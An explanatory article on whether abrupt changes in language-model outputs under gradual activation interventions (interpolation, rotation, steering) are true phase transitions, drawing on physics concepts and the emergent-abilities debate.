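# Phase transitions in language model internal representations: what sharp changes under small interventions would and would not show

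## How is a model's internal state changed gradually, and what is measured?

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through layers to predict what comes next. Researchers can change these numbers while the model runs. When they change them in small steps, the output sometimes barely changes for many steps and then changes a lot within a few. Some researchers describe this with terms physicists use for boiling water or magnets, such as phases, phase boundaries and basins. Whether these terms fit depends first on what the researchers changed and what they measured.

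In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) gradually blended the activations of two prompts in Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model. The model's top prediction is "quiet" after "The house at the end of the street was very" and "a" after "The house at the end of the street was in". They ran the model on the first prompt and, after the first layer, replaced the last word's activation with a blend of the two prompts' activations. They tried 50 evenly spaced blends, from all "very" to all "in", and each time ran the remaining layers and measured how far the result had moved. It stayed almost still at first, shifted sharply over a narrow range, and then stayed almost still again. Two other pairs of unlike prompts gave the same pattern. For three pairs of similar prompts, such as one ending in "a cloud of mist" and the other in "a cloud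 of dust", the result moved at a nearly constant rate instead of jumping.

### From text to a prediction

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Qwen2-0.5B has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. It looks up a vector of 896 numbers for each token in the prompt, and its 24 layers then modify these vectors one after another. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The vector that accumulates these updates at each token position is the residual stream. In experiments of this kind, "an activation" nearly always means the residual stream at one position after one layer.

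Each layer makes two additions. One comes from attention, which carries information between positions. An attention head (Qwen2-0.5B has 14 per layer) calculates a weight for the current position and for every earlier one, then sums the vectors at those positions, after a linear transformation, in proportion to the weights. The other comes from the MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron; many papers write "feedforward network"). The block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, puts every number in the result through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. With h for the residual stream, a layer computes

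m = h + attention(norm(h))

h_next = m + MLP(norm(m))

where "norm" stands for normalisation. Qwen2 uses a variant called RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then scales each entry by a learned factor. After the division every vector has the same length, about 30 for a vector of 896 numbers, so attention and the MLP block receive the direction of the residual stream but not its length. The length still matters. The layer adds its update to the original vector, not to the normalised copy, and the same update turns a long vector less than a short one.

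The parts of a model exchange information across layers and positions only through the residual stream, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states in a formal proposition. An experimenter who overwrites the stream at one position therefore determines everything later layers can receive from that position. Most work of this kind uses Qwen2, Llama, Gemma and GPT-2, which have a single residual stream, but some recent models are more complicated. For example, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes an architecture that widens the stream into several parallel ones and uses learned maps to combine them at each layer.

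After the last layer the model normalises the final token's vector once more and multiplies it by a matrix called the unembedding. This yields one number, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits y into probabilities:

p_i = exp(y_i) / Σ_j exp(y_j)

When the probability of any token a is divided by that of another token b, the softmax denominator cancels, which leaves log(p_a / p_b) = y_a − y_b. The difference between the two logits is therefore the log-odds of a against b.

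Greedy decoding picks the most probable token. Sampled decoding draws a token at random according to the probabilities, often after dividing the logits by a number called the temperature; higher temperatures make the draw more random. The model then adds the chosen token to the prompt and runs the whole calculation again for the next one.

### Interpolation, rotation and steering

The house example uses interpolation. If A and B are the activations of two prompts at the same layer and position, the experimenter replaces A with

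A + s(B − A)

and raises s from 0 to 1. Here s is the intervention strength, meaning the number that the experimenter varies gradually, and a plot of a measured result against it is a response curve. At s = 1 the procedure becomes activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define as overwriting activations in one run with activations saved from another.

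The meaning of the endpoint, s = 1, depends on whether the two prompts share their earlier tokens. The two house prompts differ only in their last token, so full replacement exactly reproduces the run on the second prompt. For a larger test, Janiak and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts and again replaced only the activation at the last position. At s = 1, the model then combines the last-position activation from one prompt with the nine earlier tokens of the other, a state that neither prompt produces by itself.

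The steps can also be either a fixed length or a fixed fraction of the distance between two activations. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, tried both in GPT-2 small, using hundredths of the distance for the relative steps. With fixed steps, the steepest point of the response came after 20.6 units of length on average, with a standard deviation of 5.2 (a quarter of the average). With relative steps, it came 52% of the way along on average, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points (a seventh of the average). Part of the scatter in the fixed-step results therefore came from the unequal distances between activations.

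Moving in a straight line between two activations of similar length also shortens the vector along the way and turns it at an uneven rate. Activations in that experiment had a typical length of about 56 and lay about 40 apart. Two vectors of length 56 at that distance have a midpoint of length √(56² − 20²), or about 52, which is 7% shorter than either end. Equal steps in s turn the vector about 15% faster in the middle than at the ends. Both effects are small here, but they grow with the angle between the two activations.

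Rotation avoids it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, turn an activation a towards a chosen direction while they hold its length constant:

a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · u

The vector u has length 1 and is perpendicular to a; it is obtained by removing from the chosen direction the part that lies along a. The angle θ is the intervention strength. At 0° the activation is intact, and at 90° nothing of its original direction remains. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, continue around the full circle. They first tried straight lines but found them hard to use at large lengths, because the direction barely changes far out along a line. The layers receive a normalised copy of the activation, so they add practically the same update to every point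 there.

Holding the length constant is also a choice, and it can make the model perform worse. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained simple classifiers to recognise concepts such as toxicity from the activations of seven models. Classifiers given only the direction did about as well as those given the whole vector, while those given only the length did little better than chance. But when Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations strongly, allowing a modest increase in length reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of up to 1.8. The fixed length, as well as the new direction, may therefore contribute to a collapse at large angles.

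Steering needs no second prompt to aim at. The experimenter collects activations from texts that show some behaviour and from texts that do not, averages each group, and subtracts:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

The result, a difference of means, serves as a steering vector. While the model runs, the experimenter adds a multiple of it to the residual stream at a chosen layer:

h → h + αv

The multiplier α is the intervention strength. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) computes each vector from 500 generated texts that express a concept such as "evil" or "joy" and 500 that do not. It averages the residual stream over the tokens of each text, then takes the difference between the two groups' means. It adds the vector at every position of the prompt. Other researchers add it only at the last token, or at each new token as well. These are different interventions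 even when α is the same.

Values of α are also not directly comparable across papers. If v is the raw difference of means, α = 1 shifts an activation by the full distance between the two group averages. Researchers who first rescale v to length 1 need a much larger α for the same shift if the averages are far apart. *Angular Steering* (2025) notes that activations tend to grow longer from layer to layer, so a fixed α that works at one layer may have little effect at another.

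Adding αv to an activation h changes both the activation's direction and its length, as Aparin and Gaintseva point out, so α does not measure either change alone. Suppose v is perpendicular to h. A shift as long as h turns the activation by 45° and makes it 41% longer. A shift twice as long as h turns it by 63° and more than doubles its length, and a shift ten times as long as h turns it by 84°. Equal increases in α therefore produce smaller and smaller turns, and a response curve may level off at high strength for this reason alone.

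### From activations to response curves

The measure closest to the intervention is the distance between late activations with and without the change, usually the Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences). Janiak and colleagues measure it after the last layer and divide it by its value at s = 1. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measure it at the second-to-last layer, because the last one behaves atypically, and plot the median over 30 prompts. Distance doesn't require choosing in advance which tokens matter, but it compresses hundreds or thousands of dimensions into one number. A flat stretch far from zero shows that the state stays the same distance from where it started, though it can still be moving.

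The logit difference compares the logits of two chosen answers, such as "quiet" and "a". Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most when measures disagree, because it is close to a linear function of the final residual stream. They also warn that it can rise because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's fell, and that simply damaging the model can lower the wrong answer's logit. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) used it to score steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2. The average shift was in the intended direction, but about a third of samples shifted in the opposite direction, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours. An average response curve can therefore have a shape that many of the prompts do not share.

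Probability is easier to interpret than a logit, but the same change in a logit can change the probability by very different amounts. Heimersheim and Nanda estimate that adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. To compare the whole output rather than one or two tokens, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another.

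Many questions about steering concern behaviour over whole passages, which no single token captures. Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every steering strength and used a second model, Gemma 3 12B, to label each completion as showing the concept or not. They then measured the share of the 384 completions at each strength that showed the concept. They note that sampling can miss a real change, because a concept's words may become many times more probable and still be too rare to appear. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses greedy decoding, which removes this randomness, so that any difference between two steered outputs comes from α alone, and it includes a run at α = 0 as a control. However, greedy decoding doesn't reveal small shifts in probability until they change which token ranks first.

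The same run can look smooth on one of these measures and abrupt on another. Heimersheim and Nanda show this by patching activations at successive layers of GPT-2 medium on the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". Around layer 17, the logit difference rises modestly while the probability of the right answer jumps. The right answer's rank among all tokens jumps around layer 15 and barely changes at other layers. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast with steering. Over a moderate range of steering strengths, the response was roughly linear in log-odds and S-shaped in probability.

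When a response curve turns sharply at some intervention strength, the model may have passed from one stable state to another, or it may have responded steeply but smoothly to a steadily increasing intervention. The sharpness may also come from the choice of measure or from a statistical error, so an experimenter needs measurements that can rule these out.

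## What would make a sharp change a phase transition?

A sharp turn in a response curve can support four claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that the output changes smoothly but by a large amount over a short range of intervention strengths. A stronger claim is that the curve crosses a boundary between two outputs, such as the point where "a" overtakes "quiet" as the model's top prediction. The third claim is that a system that feeds back on itself has two stable states at the same setting (bistability), or that the number or stability of its long-run states changes as the setting varies (a bifurcation). The strongest is that the change is a phase transition, which in the strict sense means a change that is non-analytic in the limit of infinite system size.

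A function is analytic if it equals a convergent power series near every point, as polynomials, exponentials and sines do. Such a function has no jumps or kinks, and its slope is finite everywhere.

### A single pass through a smooth model cannot jump

In a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, the whole calculation from input to logits is analytic if the activation function (the nonlinear function inside the MLP block) is analytic. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves this by checking each part of the calculation. Sums, products and compositions of analytic functions are analytic, and so are quotients whose denominator is never zero. Softmax divides by a sum of exponentials, which is always positive. Normalisation includes a small positive constant that keeps its denominator above zero even if every entry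 of a vector is zero. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) confirms that GELU and SiLU, two common activation functions, are analytic. The causal mask, which stops each position from using later ones, also keeps the calculation analytic because it only leaves a fixed set of terms out of a sum.

The usual interventions preserve this property. Interpolation is linear in s, steering is linear in α, and rotation uses the sine and cosine of the angle. Every logit, log-odds and probability is therefore an analytic function of intervention strength. Jones (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a steered Qwen2.5-0.5B in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*.

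Fine enough steps would therefore trace a continuous curve, however abrupt the shift looked when Janiak and colleagues blended "very" into "in" over 50 steps. The nearly flat stretches on either side can't be exactly flat, because an analytic function that is constant over any interval is constant everywhere. These constraints are weak in practice. An analytic curve can be too steep for any experiment to tell from a jump, and extremely small steps produce a staircase instead of a curve because computers round numbers.

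### Where jumps do come in

Greedy decoding turns a smooth change in logits into a sudden change of token. In the house example, the top prediction is "quiet" at one end of the path and "a" at the other. The logits move continuously, so at some point the two highest must be equal, and the chosen token switches there. This happens on any continuous path between two prompts with different top predictions, however gradually the model responds, so finding such a boundary is not evidence of separate stable states inside the model.

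In mixture-of-experts models, the output can jump even before decoding. These models replace the MLP block with many alternative blocks, called experts, and a router scores the experts for each token. In the common top-k design, only the k experts with the highest scores run, and the model adds their outputs, weighted by a softmax of their scores. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the output is smooth as long as the same k experts are selected, and jumps where the last expert included ties with the first one left out. Tied experts would receive the same weight, g, so it follows from the paper's formula that swapping one for the other changes the output by g times the difference between their outputs. With k = 2, if the other active expert has three times the weight of the tied ones, g is 1/4.

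The points where experts tie form walls between regions of activation space. Although these walls have zero volume, a path whose two ends use different experts has to cross at least one. Tran Huu and colleagues also prove that a random walk through the space eventually hits a wall with probability 1. A researcher who sees a jump in such a model should therefore first check whether the experts changed.

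ReLU, an older activation function, returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. Its slope changes suddenly from 0 to 1 at zero but its value doesn't, so a dense model with ReLU can have kinks in its response curves without jumps. *ReMoE* (2024) proposes ReLU as a replacement for top-k routing because it is continuous at zero, where top-k selection would jump.

### Bistability and hysteresis require feedback

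A forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers and stops, so it has no long-run state. Bistability and bifurcations arise when a system's output repeatedly becomes its next input.

A single number is enough to show how. Take a number m and keep replacing it with

m → tanh(2(m + h))

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and h is a setting under the experimenter's control. At h = 0, m settles at about 0.96 if it starts above zero and at about −0.96 if it starts below. The system is bistable. Now suppose the experimenter starts with h strongly negative and raises it slowly. m stays negative well past h = 0. At h ≈ 0.27 the negative stable state meets an unstable one and both vanish, which is called a saddle-node or fold bifurcation, and m moves from −0.71 to 0.99. When the experimenter lowers h again, m stays positive until h ≈ −0.27. This dependence on the direction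 of approach is hysteresis. The same equation gives the stable states of a simple model of a magnet, and lecture notes from UC San Diego use that model to explain why magnets show hysteresis when the field slowly rises and falls.

If the factor 2 in the rule becomes 0.95, only one stable state remains at each h, and the hysteresis disappears. The response is still steep, with a slope of 19 at h = 0, compared with 0.95 if m did not feed back into itself. Someone who swept h in only one direction could easily mistake this curve for a fold, but sweeping h up and back down would give the same curve both ways.

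Each update in this example is analytic, so after any finite number of updates from a fixed start, m is an analytic function of h. Only the long-run value of m can jump. Similarly, Tong (2017) notes in *Statistical Field Theory* that an energy curve can be analytic even when the position of its lowest point is not. A bifurcation therefore also depends on a limit, but it is the limit of infinitely many updates, which doesn't require a large system.

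Text generation is a feedback loop because each token a language model generates is added to its input. Jones proved that in a variant where the model's averaged next-token embedding becomes its next input, two stable cycles coexist at one setting of temperature and steering strength.

### Phase transitions in physics

The standard example is the Ising model of a magnet, a grid of N spins that each point up (+1) or down (−1). Neighbouring spins tend to align, heat disturbs the alignment, and an external field h favours one direction. The order parameter is the magnetisation, which is the average of all the spins. Cugliandolo (2021), in *Advanced Statistical Physics*, defines an order parameter as an average that is typically zero in one phase and non-zero in another. An order parameter isn't unique, since its square would also work.

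*More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (Kadanoff, 2009) distinguishes two kinds of transition. In a first-order transition, a basic quantity such as density or magnetisation jumps, as when a cold magnet's magnetisation reverses as the magnetic field passes through zero. In a continuous transition, the change is sudden but there is no jump. For example, when a magnet cools with no field applied, its magnetisation is zero down to a critical temperature and then grows from zero.

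A continuous transition can look like a jump when measured in coarse steps. *Scaling behavior of Ising systems at first-order transitions* (Fontana, 2019) quotes an exact formula for the magnetisation of an infinite two-dimensional Ising grid. On a scale with a maximum of 1, the formula gives zero at the critical temperature, 0.69 at 1% below it, and 0.90 at 10% below it.

Hysteresis is a feature of first-order transitions. As Cugliandolo explains, the state that was stable before the transition becomes metastable after it, so the system can remain there for a long time before reaching the new stable state. In a finite magnet, random fluctuations eventually reverse the magnetisation, but the typical wait grows exponentially with the side length of the grid. By Fontana's estimate for a grid with open edges at 90% of the critical temperature, increasing the side from 20 to 40 spins multiplies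 the wait by about 44, ignoring a correction that varies more slowly. Whether an experimenter sees hysteresis therefore depends on how fast the field changes compared with this wait. In a continuous transition, the old state becomes unstable at once, so the system does not remain in it in the same way.

Strictly, no finite magnet has a phase transition. Physicists derive its magnetisation and other averages from the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, with one term for each of the 2^N possible arrangements of its N spins. A finite sum of this kind is analytic and positive, so its logarithm is analytic too, but an infinite sum need not be analytic. Kadanoff recounts that physicists at a meeting in 1937 could not agree whether such a sum could explain a sharp transition, and that the chairman, Hendrik Kramers, put the question to a vote. The argument that finite systems have no phase transitions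 is exact for the Ising model. For physical systems in general, *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions* (2011) says that it rests on widely applicable assumptions and is not a rigorous theorem.

### How a smooth curve sharpens with size

Suppose a system can be in one of two states, and the log-odds between them equal N times h, where N is the size of the system and h is the intervention strength. The probability of the first state is then

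p = 1 / (1 + exp(−Nh))

This is a logistic curve. It reaches 10% where Nh = −ln 9 and 90% where Nh = ln 9, so the rise between those levels takes up a width in h of

2 ln 9 / N ≈ 4.39 / N

The width is 0.44 for N = 10, 0.044 for N = 100 and 0.0044 for N = 1,000. The curve is analytic at each of these sizes. In the limit of infinite N, p is 0 for every negative h and 1 for every positive h, so the curve is discontinuous at h = 0.

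One logistic curve cannot show whether such a limit exists. Stretching the curve for N = 1,000 horizontally by a factor of 100 makes it identical to the curve for N = 10, and the scale of the horizontal axis is often arbitrary, as with the multiplier α of a steering vector. Evidence for a transition has to come from curves at several sizes, with h measured in a unit that means the same thing at each size.

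A cold Ising magnet behaves much like this two-state system. Near zero field, Fontana gives its average magnetisation in two dimensions as approximately

m = m₀ tanh(β m₀ h L²)

where L is the side of the grid, β is the inverse temperature and m₀ is the magnetisation of an infinite magnet without a field. L² is the number of spins. The spins mostly point the same way and reverse together, so each one adds to the effect of the field, and the curve steepens in proportion to their number. If m is plotted against hL² instead of h, the curves for different sizes fall on top of one another. This is the basic method of finite-size scaling, which studies how a transition sharpens and shifts as a system grows in order to infer what happens in the infinite limit.

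If N spins point up or down independently, each with log-odds h of pointing up, the expected share pointing up follows the same logistic curve in h whether N is 10 or 10 million. But the probability that a majority points up rises more sharply as N grows, because the share varies less by chance. For large N, the width of this rise is about 5.1/√N, or 0.51 for 100 spins and 0.051 for 10,000. Sharpening with size is therefore good evidence of collective behaviour only if the measure wouldn't also sharpen for independent spins.

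When researchers label whole completions, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues did in their steering experiments, longer completions could give a steeper curve even if steering affected each sentence separately. This would happen if the label depended on whether most of the sentences showed the concept.

### What "size" could mean for a language model

A large grid of spins follows the same rules as a small one. Language models have no measure of size as obvious as the number of spins, and the possible measures lead to different limits.

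Width, the number of entries in each activation, is the closest analogue of the number of spins. If many neurons pushed the output in the same direction, the log-odds might grow with width. But a wider model has newly trained weights, and training may change how strongly each neuron contributes. Depth resembles time more than volume, since the layers act one after another. But each layer usually has its own weights, so adding layers doesn't repeat the same operation.

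Text length is easier to work with because a researcher can vary it without retraining. In *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions*, Toji, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) used text length as the system size for something much simpler than a language model. They studied a random grammar in which symbols multiply and tend to copy their neighbours, less strongly as a temperature parameter rises. They generated texts of 16 to 4,096 symbols and used an order parameter that measures how far some symbols dominate. The text changed from ordered to disordered at a temperature of about 0.24, and the signs of a transition grew stronger with length.

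The result surprised them because physicists generally expect no transition in a one-dimensional chain whose members interact only with near neighbours. They suggest that symbols now far apart may have interacted when the text was short, and that the effect persists. The experiment shows that text length can serve as system size, but not whether it does so in a trained transformer.

The number of examples is another candidate. If each example in a prompt added the same amount to the log-odds between two answers, the two-state formula would apply with N as the number of examples. For training, the relevant quantity may be a ratio. Early work on perceptrons, which are very simple neural networks, found that what they can learn changes sharply at a critical ratio of training examples to weights (reviewed in Hong and Hong, 2025, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language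 Models*). In the corresponding limit, both numbers go to infinity while their ratio stays fixed.

Even with a clear definition of size, results from small systems can be misleading. Cugliandolo gives the example of the Potts model, which is like the Ising model except that each spin has q possible values instead of two. In two dimensions with q = 5, the transition is first-order, but fluctuations extend over about 2,500 grid sites, so a researcher would need a much larger grid to identify it correctly. With q = 20, fluctuations extend over fewer than three sites, and a small grid is enough. Nobody knows the comparable scale for a language model, so testing a few model sizes may not show which kind of change is present.

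### The case for a looser use of "phase"

We use the word "phase" for water, which is finite, so finiteness alone is no reason to reject the word for language models. Hohm (2026), in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, notes that a bucket of water holds around 10^25 molecules, a finite number, so its properties are still analytic when it freezes, but they change so sharply that for all practical purposes the change is a jump. Kadanoff goes further and describes phases as the product of extrapolating from real objects to an infinite ideal. Some physicists have also tried to define transitions directly for small systems, as *Phase Transition in Small System* reports.

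Liquid water turns into vapour abruptly when it boils, but according to lecture notes from the University of Helsinki, it can also become vapour without any transition if its temperature and pressure follow a path around the critical point, where the boiling line ends. A smooth path between two kinds of model behaviour therefore doesn't prove that an abrupt change on another path is an illusion.

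In its looser sense, "phase" can describe a range of settings over which a model behaves in much the same way, with a fast change at the edge. This is useful to someone choosing a steering strength, who needs to know how much they can change it before the model's behaviour changes. Hong and Hong use the term similarly for training. They trained a 3.6-million-parameter model on Shakespeare's text, letter by letter, and saw several statistics of its output shift together as it began to form coherent words. They treat this coherence as an order parameter. Because they used only one model size, the experiment cannot show whether the shift would sharpen in larger models. They also cite a caution by Bahri and colleagues that "phase transition" is a metaphor in deep learning, because training takes place far from the thermal equilibrium that the physical theory describes.

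Calling a sharp change a phase transition in the looser sense doesn't justify the predictions of the physical theory. Physicists expect a first-order transition to show metastable states, hysteresis under fast enough sweeps, and a width that shrinks in a known way as the system grows. One steep curve in one language model isn't yet enough reason to expect any of these.

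## How can a smooth internal change look like a jump in the output?

Several steps of calculation usually lie between a model's activations and the number a researcher plots, and some of them make a steady change in the activations look abrupt. The softmax turns a linear change in the logits into an S-curve in probability, and greedy decoding turns that S-curve into a step. Yes/no judgements and exact-match scoring have similar effects.

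### Softmax and greedy decoding

Suppose the log-odds of answer a against answer b rise in a straight line with intervention strength s:

log(p_a / p_b) = k(s − s₀)

Here k is the slope and s₀ is the strength at which the two answers are equally likely. If other tokens have almost no probability, p_a follows the same logistic curve as the two-state system, with k in place of N, so its 10-to-90% width is 4.39/k. For example, if the log-odds rise from −10 to 10 as s goes from 0 to 1, then k is 20 and the width is 0.22. At s = 0.25 the log-odds have covered a quarter of their range, but the probability is only 0.7%. When more tokens have non-negligible probability, the curve may not be S-shaped. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model, most tokens' probabilities rise to a peak and then fall as steering grows stronger.

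Sampling at temperature T divides the log-odds by T, so the width becomes 4.39T/k. At T = 0.1, the width in the example shrinks from 0.22 to 0.022. Greedy decoding is the limit as T approaches zero, where the width is zero and the output switches at s₀. This switch is equally abrupt for k = 20 and k = 0.2, so it shows where the two answers tie but not how steeply the model responds.

These effects cannot explain the sharp shift between the two house prompts, which Janiak and colleagues measured before the unembedding and the softmax.

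### Yes/no judges and exact matches

Suppose texts differ by degrees in some quality Z, such as how angry they sound, and a judge answers "yes" whenever Z exceeds a cut-off τ. The researcher then plots the share of texts above the cut-off at each strength:

A(s) = P(Z_s > τ)

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, for model size, that A can change sharply even if the distribution of Z changes smoothly. The sharpness depends on how much Z varies across texts. If Z follows a normal distribution with a fixed spread, the share of "yes" answers goes from 10% to 90% while the average moves by 2.56 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 to 10, that is about 2.6 points if the standard deviation is 1, but only about half a point if it is 0.2, so the answers change faster in the second case even if the average moves at the same steady rate in both.

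Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo deliberately created such a jump in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They trained small networks of increasing size to compress and reconstruct images, and the average squared error fell smoothly with size. They then measured the share of images with an error below a fixed cut-off. For some cut-offs, the networks seemed to acquire the ability to reconstruct images suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no study that had tested whether human judgement has similar cut-offs. A language model that labels steered texts as showing a concept or not may have them too, so it helps to also collect a graded score.

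Exact-match scoring counts an answer as right only if every token is right. If each of L tokens is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^L. The expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p), which changes in a straight line with p. For a 20-token answer:

| Accuracy per token | Expected number of wrong tokens | Chance that all 20 are right |
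|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.82 |

Between the last two rows, the average answer loses less than one wrong token, yet the exact-match rate more than doubles.

Errors in real answers are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. If one wrong token makes others more likely, the errors are concentrated in fewer answers and the exact-match rate is higher than p^L. In the extreme case, where every answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong, the rate is p, so a smooth change in p no longer looks like a jump.

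Exact match also delays a rise more than it steepens it. Suppose the log-odds that each token is right equal k(s − s₀). The exact-match rate for a 20-token answer then reaches 50% at 3.3/k beyond s₀, when 97% of tokens are right. It rises from 10% to 90% over an interval of 3.14/k, compared with 4.39/k for a single token. For very long answers this interval approaches 3.08/k, so a much narrower rise would need another cause.

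### How one early token can change a whole answer

Because generated tokens feed back into the input, an early choice can commit the model to one answer. For example, a model asked to name the British head of state may first write that the year is 2021 or 2024, which lead to different monarchs. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, searched for such forking tokens in GPT-3.5. At each token in an answer, they substituted each probable alternative, sampled many completions, and used a second model to extract the final answers. In one question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely outcome until token 34, when nearly all the probability moved to a wrong answer, Mia Sara. They found many forking tokens across seven tasks, including some punctuation marks.

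How abruptly the output changes depends on the decoding method. Suppose the first token is A with probability q and B otherwise, and the answer ends in X 95% of the time after A and 5% of the time after B. With sampling, the probability of X is 0.05 + 0.9q, so an intervention that raises q from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the probability of X by 1.8 percentage points. With greedy decoding, the same intervention switches the first token from B to A and may change everything after it.

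*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes three cases of this in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In each, weakening a direction in the model's activations that favours common tokens changed a single greedy token and then the answer to a school maths problem. In one problem, the unmodified model wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left the birthday host out of the count. The modified model wrote "invited" instead, included the host and got the right answer. In all three cases, the new token was already the unmodified model's second or third choice. The cases illustrate the mechanism but do not show how common it is.

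Rounding errors alone can change which token a model outputs. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran models in BF16 and FP16, two ways of storing numbers in 16 bits, with the same prompts and greedy decoding. Across six models and three benchmarks, 49% to 100% of the answers differed between the two formats. For Qwen2.5-3B on a set of school maths problems, switching formats changed whether the final answer was correct for 19% of prompts.

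Of 100 answers from the small model TinyLlama, 59 differed between formats. Where these answers diverged, the gap between the top two logits had a median of about 0.00001, and in 30 cases it was exactly zero. At comparable points in the answers that agreed, the median gap was 5.9. The size of this gap predicted which tokens would switch, but the rounding error that had built up over the model's 22 layers did not. More precise arithmetic makes such switches rarer. For a 7-billion-parameter model, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that over 90% of answers diverged between computing set-ups in BF16, but only 2.2% did in 32-bit arithmetic.

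A long answer is likely to contain a few steps where the top two tokens are nearly tied, even though such near-ties are rare at any one step. In the experiments by Du, Khan and colleagues, the top two logits were within 0.001 of each other at 0.7% to 1.4% of steps. At a rate of 1%, a 200-token answer would contain two near-ties on average. A very weak steering vector can therefore change many greedy answers without moving the model's internal state across any special boundary. A researcher can estimate how many of the changes come from near-ties by adding random vectors of the same length and counting how many answers change.

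### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers studying model size have argued about the same effects. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that it couldn't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On many tasks, accuracy stayed near chance over a wide range of sizes and then rose sharply. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, cite three-digit addition, where accuracy was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

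If an answer consisted of three digits that the model got right independently, the exact-match formula would convert these scores to per-digit accuracies of 22%, 43% and 93%. Those accuracies rise less abruptly than the scores, and fairly steadily with the logarithm of model size.

Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many reported jumps arose this way. They tested four GPT-3 models, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, on two arithmetic tasks. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy rose sharply with model size. The improvement was smooth when they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct the answer.

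They also found that small test sets had hidden the abilities of small models. A model that gets 0.5% of questions right will score zero on a 100-question test about 61% of the time. With more test questions, every GPT-3 model scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as p^L predicts.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examines published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the abilities that earlier researchers had labelled emergent appeared under either exact string match or a multiple-choice score that gives full credit or none. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, the paper replaces the multiple-choice score with the Brier score, which sums the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, and the jumps disappear. It concludes that some claimed emergent abilities were products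 of measurement, but states that this does not rule out genuine ones.

### Replies, and where the dispute stands

Berti and colleagues object that edit distance, one of the replacement measures, is a poor measure of arithmetic, because a model that gives 2724 instead of 9724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. That is a good reason not to measure skill by edit distance, but it doesn't show that the model's outputs changed abruptly. Berti and colleagues also point out that a logarithmic vertical axis can make a rise from 10% to nearly 100% look modest, and that some tasks show jumps even on measures with partial credit. One of their examples is French-to-English translation scored with BLEU, which counts short word sequences shared with a reference translation. This example is weak because simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues show that BLEU itself falls sharply when the error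 rate per token rises slightly.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, offered stronger evidence. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them throughout training. On two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, accuracy began to rise above chance only once the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, fell to about 2.2. The probability the models gave to the correct option began to rise at the same point.

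They argue that the earlier improvement in the Brier score was not yet learning. With four options, a model that always puts all its probability on one option scores 1.5 on average, and one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Neither score requires any knowledge of the questions, so only scores below 0.75 count as progress. By their reading, only the largest LaMDA model beat the equivalent baseline in the earlier comparison, which would make the smooth Brier curves compatible with a late onset of learning.

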